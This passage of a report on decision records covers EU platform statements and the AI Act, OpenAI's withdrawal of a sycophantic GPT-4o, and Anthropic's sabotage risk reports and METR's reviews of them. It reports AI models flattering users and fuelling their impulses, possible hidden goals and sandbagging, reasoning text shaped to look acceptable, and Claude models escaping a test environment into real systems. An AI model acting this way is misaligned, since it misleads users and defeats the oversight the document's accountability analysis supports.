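| 1. What did someone assert? | partial | 7 | 1 |
| 2. Why was it unsettled? | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3. On what material? | full | 7 | 1 |
| 4. Who or what decided? | full | 25 | 25 |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | full | 7 | 1 |
| 6. What status resulted? | full | 25 | 25 |
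| 7. What does it not establish? | partial | 0 | 0 |
| 8. What must stay true? | none | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10. How can someone challenge it? | none | 0 | 0 |

The form therefore covers four questions fully, two partly and four not at all. Platforms could have answered the last four in the free-text fields, but only two statements addressed any of them. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least signals doubt. The other told a host that they could resume offering short-term stays by updating the registration details.

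The results for question 5 reflect worse on the platforms, because the form has a required field for this answer. In 18 of the 25 statements, none of the free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Brandes had expected most platforms to answer the question in full.

The number rises to 24 under the stricter reading, which adds six statements that give a reason narrower than the general ground but do not describe the item itself. One of them, for example, rejects a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue". Brandes adopted the stricter reading after seeing the first 13 statements, and rightly reports the original rule's results as the main ones. The one statement that passes both readings lists two permissions that a browser extension requested and did not use, so the developer knows what to fix and could also prove the platform wrong.

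Brandes counts text as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type on the same ground. TikTok's misinformation statements were not in the sample, but they would probably count as generic, because TikTok used the same text for two different videos.

Platforms have to tell users directly how to challenge a decision, so leaving this information out of the database is not a failing. Brandes did not see the statements that users received, which may also be more detailed in other ways.

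The sample is small. Even if the 25 platforms had been chosen at random, a result of 18 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to 86%. The sample also gives a small national marketplace the same weight as Pinterest, so it cannot show what share of the billions of statements lack a reason. Nobody has repeated the grading independently. Brandes devised the questions, mapped the form, made the final decision on the grades, and corrected three of the grades for the form.

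### What a format check can catch

The European Commission's system rejects a statement if a required field is missing, according to its *API and Schema* page. Brandes tested how much such a check can achieve, using three invented decision records rather than DSA statements. Brandes made 164 copies, put one deliberate defect in each, and ran them through the format check supplied with the record format.

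| Defect | Copies | Caught by the format check |
|---|---|---|
| A required field deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer left blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two entries that contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

Three stricter checks caught the rest, as Brandes had designed them to. Brandes also chose the defects knowing what the format check could detect. The test therefore shows which kinds of defect get past the format check, but 51 out of 164 is not an estimate of how often such a check works in practice.

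Some real statements contain meaningless or false entries, which are worse than blanks. One platform had filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", the French for "empty". Another admitted that it did not know when the user had posted the content and had entered the date of its own decision because the upload required a date. A stricter check for empty fields would accept both entries.

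### The AI Act's logs and right to an explanation

The DSA covers only content moderation. For decisions about jobs, credit or welfare, the relevant EU law is the AI Act of 2024. It requires *high-risk* AI systems, including software for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A rejected applicant who complains after seven months may therefore find that the log has been deleted.

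The Act does not require these records to include anyone's reasons. It is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The logs of these systems must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result, but they do not have to show what convinced that person.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation. According to Brandes, the explanation must cover how the AI system contributed and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike a DSA statement, the explanation is given only on request and does not go into a public database. An organisation that wrote nothing down when it decided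 would have to reconstruct its reasons after receiving a request, and could end up rationalising the decision.

Both sets of duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to postpone the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them were also postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet, whereas the DSA's duties apply in full.

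### Standard forms or specific reasons

Standard fields make comparison possible. Researchers found the conflict between X's statements and its reports because both covered the same activity and a computer could count the entries. They could not have done this with hundreds of millions of individually written letters. Papaevangelou and Votta note that the Commission may be able to use such discrepancies in its proceedings against X.

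GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, complained that TikTok users often cannot tell why the platform suspended their account or removed their post, and so cannot argue against a mistake. The complaint is one side's case, but the statements quoted above are consistent with it. Independent reviewers can also lack the information they need. Users may take a dispute to an out-of-court body, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms did not supply the content the centre needed to review the decision.

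Disputed decisions are wrong often enough for this to matter. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved in one period. This is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

The form could be more informative. Ranucci and colleagues propose adding a required field for the kind of rule, so that platforms no longer have to report a missing seller's address as a harm, and making some of the optional fields compulsory. Both changes would help researchers, though platforms may fill new compulsory fields with entries like "VIDE". For users, the most useful addition would be one sentence about the item, like the one about the browser extension. If that sentence might identify someone, the platform could send it to the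 user and leave it out of the public copy.

At 26 million statements a day, software would have to write most of those sentences. Researchers have already used language models to match published statements to the relevant passages of a platform's terms. Users might find these matches helpful, but a model given only the statement and the terms cannot determine why the platform acted. The system that made the decision would have to produce the explanation at the time, and someone would still need to test whether the stated reason was the real one.

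## OpenAI's 2025 release and withdrawal of a flattering model

Platforms file billions of short statements in the EU's database, and many give no specific reason. In spring 2025, by contrast, the AI company OpenAI explained at length its decision to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. It had released the model even though some of its own testers thought it seemed slightly off.

The model was an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled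 their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving acceptably, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May.

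### How approval came to outweigh honesty

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

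Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w > 0.8(1-w)+0.5w, \quad\text{so}\quad w>\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The main signal always scores the honest answer higher, but training favours flattery once approval counts for more than a third of the total score. OpenAI does not give the real weights in its accounts.

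### The evidence before the release

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which two New York Times journalists spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the model and tried a handful on real users. The favourite became known inside the company as HH. The table combines this reporting with OpenAI's 2 May account.

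| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
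| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". A test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

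OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of testers' subjective impressions, when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and now calls this the wrong decision.

The decision assumed that if users approve of a model in a short trial, it is serving them well. That is often true, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a person who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant will give a thumbs-up. The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it. The model was likely to do well in the test whether it had become more useful or only more flattering.

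Return visits are a similarly unreliable sign that users benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun studying ChatGPT's emotional effects the previous autumn, partly by following 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not prove that heavy use does harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

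It is harder to say how much weight the testers' complaint deserved. It was vague, and anyone who knows how the release turned out is likely to overrate it in hindsight. The complaint was a serious warning if testers said that only one new version in twenty felt off, but it meant little if they said so about half of them. OpenAI has the history needed to work this out but did not include it in either account.

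### What OpenAI wrote before and after the complaints

OpenAI's public statements at release contained none of this. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes" that made the model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify.

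OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second explanation, which disclosed the testers' doubts and OpenAI's reasons for overriding them. He compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second explanation is unusually candid, but OpenAI wrote it a week after the release, when it already knew the result.

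OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the journalists' reporting on one important point. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if nobody included that discussion in the formal test results. But the employees were recalling events from months earlier, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect, so an outsider would need the original messages to decide.

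Even the dated release notes include later edits. The entry for 29 April links to the explanation that OpenAI published on 2 May, so someone must have revised it later, and the page does not mark the change. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quoted most of the 25 April entry while Altman was still promising fixes, and the quoted wording has not changed.

OpenAI did not examine its choice of replacement in either explanation. It told users that the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included the March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This trade-off may have been defensible, but users could not tell that OpenAI had made it.

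### What became of the promises

On 2 May OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before launches and to make six other changes. Its later documents show progress on some of these changes but do not mention others.

| Promise | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores published in August 2025, but no section on it in the August 2026 report on ChatGPT's default models | Kept at first, later not reported |
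| Let bad behaviour block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Blocking alignment tests for one model in 2026, before staff could use it | Altered |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with volunteers in some cases | No mention in the release notes up to August 2026 | Not reported |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | No release note explains how testers' concerns affected a launch | Not reported |
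| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Simulated long conversations, and checks for harmful answers during live trials | Kept |
| Measure better whether models follow the Model Spec | New tests of emotional reliance and, in 2026, of alignment | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle updates and list known limitations | Limitations listed in June 2025, but often missing in 2026 | Partly kept |

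OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and the card does not make clear whether the same grading method produced the published results. If it did, the results share a weakness with the April A/B test, because the model may have learned to satisfy the grader.

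In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, *GPT-5.6*, covers both but has no section on sycophancy. These tests don't fully substitute for sycophancy tests, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the model. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

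The same card describes a launch decision much like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of answers from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the version it replaced. The test is deliberately difficult, and versions from before June had done worse than both. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers. It released the model and promised to investigate why the simulations and the trials gave different results.

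Once again, good results from live users outweighed a warning. But this time OpenAI looked for harmful answers instead of relying on whether users were pleased, and it published the conflicting evidence on the day of the release, so a later reviewer will not have to rely on anyone's memory of it. The card does not say how many live conversations OpenAI checked, which matters because conversations about self-harm are rare and a short trial could miss an increase. It also does not say what result would make OpenAI withdraw the model, so the promise to keep monitoring has no review trigger.

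OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word "blocking" most clearly, for alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests, along with other safeguards, because of the model's ability to hack and act on its own. They are a stronger check than the one OpenAI promised in 2025, but they address a different danger, since the earlier promise was about personality and reliability in conversation.

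OpenAI has announced changes inconsistently. In June 2025 it warned in its release notes that a voice update could produce gibberish or sounds like advertisements. The same month it announced the withdrawal of an update to another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected more problem content. The notes have no entry for that update's release, less than a week earlier. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally reduced it at a second setting as well. It did not list either change in the notes until 4 February. Users can judge speed, but they may not notice if answers become less accurate.

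### Critics of the reliance on user approval

Some critics think the problem is OpenAI's aim of keeping users coming back. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to do this was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update is unlikely to explain most of these cases because it was available for only about five days. They are more relevant to the versions that people used for months, including the one OpenAI restored.

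OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company wants to help users reach their goals. She said it looks at whether they return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A similar assumption failed in April. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal gives staff a reason to read a rise in usage as good news, though a company can pursue growth and still block a harmful model.

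### Anthropic's account of Claude Code

Anthropic published a comparable explanation in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
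- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The agent carried on without a record of why it had made its previous choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader set then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

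The first change is the closest parallel to OpenAI's decision. Anthropic knew from its tests that the change would slightly lower intelligence and make waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. It explained its reasons in a message inside the program when it made the change. Anthropic later gave more weight to complaints than to the fact that most users had left the setting at medium. People often leave defaults alone, so that fact was weak evidence of approval.

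LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for having "silently degraded" its product for seven weeks before explaining why. "Silently" is unfair as a description of the first change, which Anthropic had announced. The complaint about delay is stronger, because many users spent those weeks assuming they were at fault. Anthropic replies that users' reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It has promised broader tests and more gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

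An outsider can learn from both companies what changed and when, which tests missed the problem, and what the company intends to do differently. Neither company names the person who approved the release or the result that would have stopped it. After Anthropic changed the default, a user who had saved the March message could compare the original reason with the later account, but OpenAI's users had nothing similar.

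A few lines written before the GPT-4o release would have supplied it. This version is invented:

> *Assumption.* If users approve of the model in a short trial, it serves them well. We also trained it on user approval, so the trial is a weak test of this. *Evidence against.* Some testers think the model is too eager to agree, and we have no test for that. *Review trigger.* After one day, staff will compare 500 of its answers about users' plans with the old version's. We will withdraw it if it praises bad plans more often than the old version does.

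The team might still have released the model, but it would have found it harder to give the A/B test as the main reason right after writing that the test was weak. The trigger would have saved a day or two at most, since OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday. The record would be more useful now, because OpenAI could use a file of such notes to count how often its testers' doubts had proved right, and an investigator could check whether anyone had named sycophancy before the release.

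## Written risk arguments for releasing frontier AI models

Some AI companies now publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use or release. These are much longer than the invented note about GPT-4o, and they deal with catastrophes rather than flattery. The main example is Anthropic's risk reports, which began with a pilot in October 2025 and are structured like safety cases.

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines one danger from its model Claude Opus 4, *sabotage risk*. This is the chance that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, such as falsifying the results of safety research. The report does not cover harm by people who misuse the model. It also excludes sycophancy, so its argument would not cover a repeat of the GPT-4o episode.

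### Three claims and nine pathways

Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible", mainly because of three claims.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | What could make the claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Test results, frequent mistakes in daily use, and similar weaknesses in earlier models | The model might be underperforming on purpose, which Anthropic thought very unlikely |
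| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning when a task is complex | Three tests of covert sabotage, in which it did poorly | Better prompting or training might have produced better results |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An audit using simulated situations, and monitoring of use inside the company | It might still misbehave in rare, isolated situations |

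Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and rated each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. In one of the nine, a model used throughout a major government slants the information that reaches officials. Anthropic gave two strong reasons to think Opus 4 would not cause a catastrophe this way: governments adopt new technology cautiously, and the model has no consistent goals that would lead it to try. Anthropic rated the chance that users would notice as only a moderate reason.

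The point about governments is an assumption about customers, so testing the model cannot confirm it. Anthropic could only state what would show it to be false, and it did so for this claim and twelve others.

### Conditions that would undermine the argument

The pilot ends with a table of thirteen claims that its conclusion depends on, each with an example of something that would cast doubt on it. The table gives each assumption a trigger for review, which Boeing's coordination sheets did not do. Five of the claims are below.

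| What the argument depends on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every model in wide use | Anthropic gives a newly trained model to many users, even if they are all its own staff |
| The audit still works on the model in question | A new model reasons better by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it in a risky setting |
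| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the important work in one such area, and no expert regularly checks it in enough depth |
| Progress is gradual | A new model goes through at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, as the last model covered |

Conditions with numbers are easier to apply than vague ones, such as a "credible" report about a government. When Anthropic applied all the conditions to its newer models, it found that the argument also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which more often recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic had released those two models before it finished the pilot. The conditions therefore marked the argument's limits accurately, but meeting one required Anthropic to revise the argument, not to hold back the model.

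Opus 4 had been on sale since May 2025, so the pilot risk argument, finished in October, cannot have influenced its release. Anthropic acknowledged this. Its policy did not yet require such an argument, and the company wrote the pilot as practice for more capable models.

### What METR agreed with and could not check

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the pilot. It gave METR the unredacted text, an internal review, and written and spoken answers to questions. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk was very low and that the argument extended to Opus 4.1.

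METR agreed with the conclusion more than with the reasoning. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. Anthropic revised the pilot in response, and the final review lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. All three significant problems concern how much the evidence could show:

- Anthropic had not shown that a model would need to write down simple thoughts about its goals, so clean reasoning text was weaker evidence than it claimed.
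- A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted its audit.
- For two pathways, sabotaging safety research and corrupting training data, Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the actions required.

METR also wanted Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. The pilot did this for its assumptions but not for the evidence behind the three claims. A reader could not tell, for example, whether the claim about unreliability rested mostly on formal tests or on impressions from daily use. That evidence included the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules, which seemed irrelevant to METR because it shows little about whether the model can carry out a complex task.

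METR could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview with a volunteer is weak evidence that they were accurate.

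The public text leaves out details that METR saw about how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR considered Anthropic's redactions reasonable and confirmed that the text marks each one. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list. Anthropic read the review before it came out, under a nondisclosure agreement, but METR says the company changed nothing in it.

### One assumption from 2025 to 2026

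One of METR's questions exposed a wrong answer. METR asked whether Anthropic's training had rewarded or penalised the *reasoning text* that models like Opus 4 write before they answer. People and monitoring software read this text for signs of trouble, but it is useful only if it reflects what actually influences the model. If training rewards or penalises the text itself, the model may learn to write text that looks acceptable, whatever is influencing its answer.

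Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the pilot, where it says that training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic adds that it had moved away from this practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on their reasoning text, but had no strict policy against it.

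Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* states that the company had not observed "importantly illegible or unfaithful reasoning" in Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, though its tools for studying the question were limited.

The August report weakened the assumption again. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic disclosed that reasoning text had accidentally leaked into the calculation of rewards for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It estimated that this had happened in at least 2.7% of training episodes and introduced controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%. The percentage doesn't show how much the leak changed what the models write. But Anthropic, which had earlier called the pressure negligible, has now measured it, so later reviewers can compare this figure with the next one.

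### The regular reports of 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate some of its own research. The company acknowledges on its policy page that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. Later in February it rewrote its safety policy to require *Risk Reports* covering all its models, including any that only its staff use.

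In the first of these, the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated four risks. It rated the risks of sabotage and of people using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

Its argument about sabotage differs from the pilot's. In 2025 Anthropic's leading claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of work. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, so Anthropic relied more on evidence about the model's goals. It claimed that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that Anthropic's audit had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the audit.

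These claims depend on one another. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that a model has dangerous goals, and *m* the chance that the audit would miss them. If a model without such goals always passes, the chance that a model that has passed still has them is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)}.$$

With invented values of 5% for *p* and 10% for *m*, passing the audit lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. If *m* is 80% instead, the chance only falls to 4%, so passing provides almost no reassurance. METR's worry about models that recognise tests concerns *m*. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the conclusion.

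Part of the evidence for a low *p* is that many people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 was similar. This inference resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, but Anthropic wrote down that its inference holds only if there is a recent, widely used predecessor with similar training and abilities.

Other evidence was weaker. Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. To check, it had Opus 4.5 score the tasks for this danger from 0 to 100, and no score was above 18. But the scoring failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the training of that model's successor.

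Anthropic also explicitly assumes that Opus 4.6 might misbehave in rare ways that no test had found, including in settings that matter. In the rest of the report's argument, it therefore has to show that security and monitoring would limit the damage.

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. In three cases, and later a fourth, Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic searched the records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,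 2026), so the review was prompted by a competitor's disclosure rather than by a measurement Anthropic had chosen in advance.

The August report also revealed a failed safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these filters in May 2025, so the gap must have included February 2026, when the company listed them among its protections. A written argument can name the right safeguard and still be wrong about whether it is on. An automatic test that sent a harmless request through every route into the model each day could have triggered a review.

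### Who decides, and when Anthropic must write again

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision on a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out.

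The reports are also supposed to explain whether the benefits of training and releasing the models justify the risks. In February Anthropic argued that they did, because its work kept it in a position to do useful things such as safety research and informing the public. Unlike a safety case, this kind of argument could let a company accept a rising risk by claiming rising benefits. Anthropic had attached conditions to the pilot's safety claims, but it attached none to the benefits.

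Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company changed this because it now thinks that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. The policy also says that outside bodies should ideally judge whether each developer's risk argument is good enough.

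Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion whenever it publicly released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than those already covered. An AI-generated article by Smith relays a claim from the forum LessWrong that Anthropic broke this rule when it gave its model Mythos Preview to outside partners. Anthropic published a risk update on that model in April, including a section on observations that could change its assessment. An AI-generated summary is poor evidence of a breach, but compliance with the rule is open to dispute because Anthropic itself decides which models are significantly more capable. Anthropic revised its approach to these interim updates in May.

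Reports published on a fixed schedule also become outdated quickly. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, a delay Mowshowitz considers long given the current pace of development.

### What the later reviews added

METR has reviewed two of the 2026 arguments. For the one about sabotage by Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic then sent METR a revised version. METR published its opinion of both versions on 12 March and expected the public text to change to match the revision in content, though not word for word (METR, 2026). Until it did, people who read only the public text saw an argument that Anthropic had already improved. METR explains in an appendix how its two reviews differ.

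The section on automated research in the February *Risk Report* did worse. It covers the danger that AI systems will speed up research, including AI research, faster than society can cope, and takes up about five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage. In its updated review, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. Anthropic again agreed to changes, which METR (2026) expected to appear in the public version. In August the company expressed less confidence about this danger than it had in February.

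These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. It is much less clear whether they could have affected its release decisions, because METR cannot stop a launch and each time agreed to review an argument about a model already in use.

### What the EU, California and New York require

Anthropic began publishing risk arguments voluntarily, but governments now ask for some of the same information. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying with the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The table covers its rules for large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

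| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Why it considers the risks acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed | A general safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office sees the full Model Report; the public sees at most a summary | The public sees the documents with redactions; a state emergency office receives summaries of the risks from internal use |
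| How long the company keeps it | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Five years for any information it redacts |
| What forces an update | One of the listed conditions comes true, the model or its use changes materially, or a serious incident occurs; otherwise usually every six months for the most capable models | A new or substantially modified model requires a new report; the company must also review its framework every year |

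The Code comes much closer to requiring a decision record. A signatory has to give its reasons for going ahead and name the circumstances in which those reasons would no longer hold. If one of those circumstances arises, it has to update the report. The table at the end of Anthropic's pilot works the same way. A company could still weaken the requirement by listing only unlikely circumstances. The AI Office could object, but outsiders may never see the list.

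SB 53 makes more material public but requires less reasoning. A company must summarise its assessments and their results, but it need not explain why the results justified a release or what would change its mind. The law helps with fidelity by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting employees who report serious dangers. A company that redacts a document must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

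New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Being able to repeat the tests would have helped later reviewers. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of its terms with ones close to California's. New York's law still gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

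Both state laws deal with catastrophic risk, so neither would have required OpenAI to explain its decision about a flattering model. A company may also split its reasons among several documents, so a reviewer may have to put the argument together from all of them. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, Risk Reports may meet some legal requirements, but the company will deal with others separately.

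### Companies as judges of their own models

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. For example, Anthropic's staff had to correct the wrong answer about training pressure themselves, because nobody else had the data, but they rechecked it only after METR asked.

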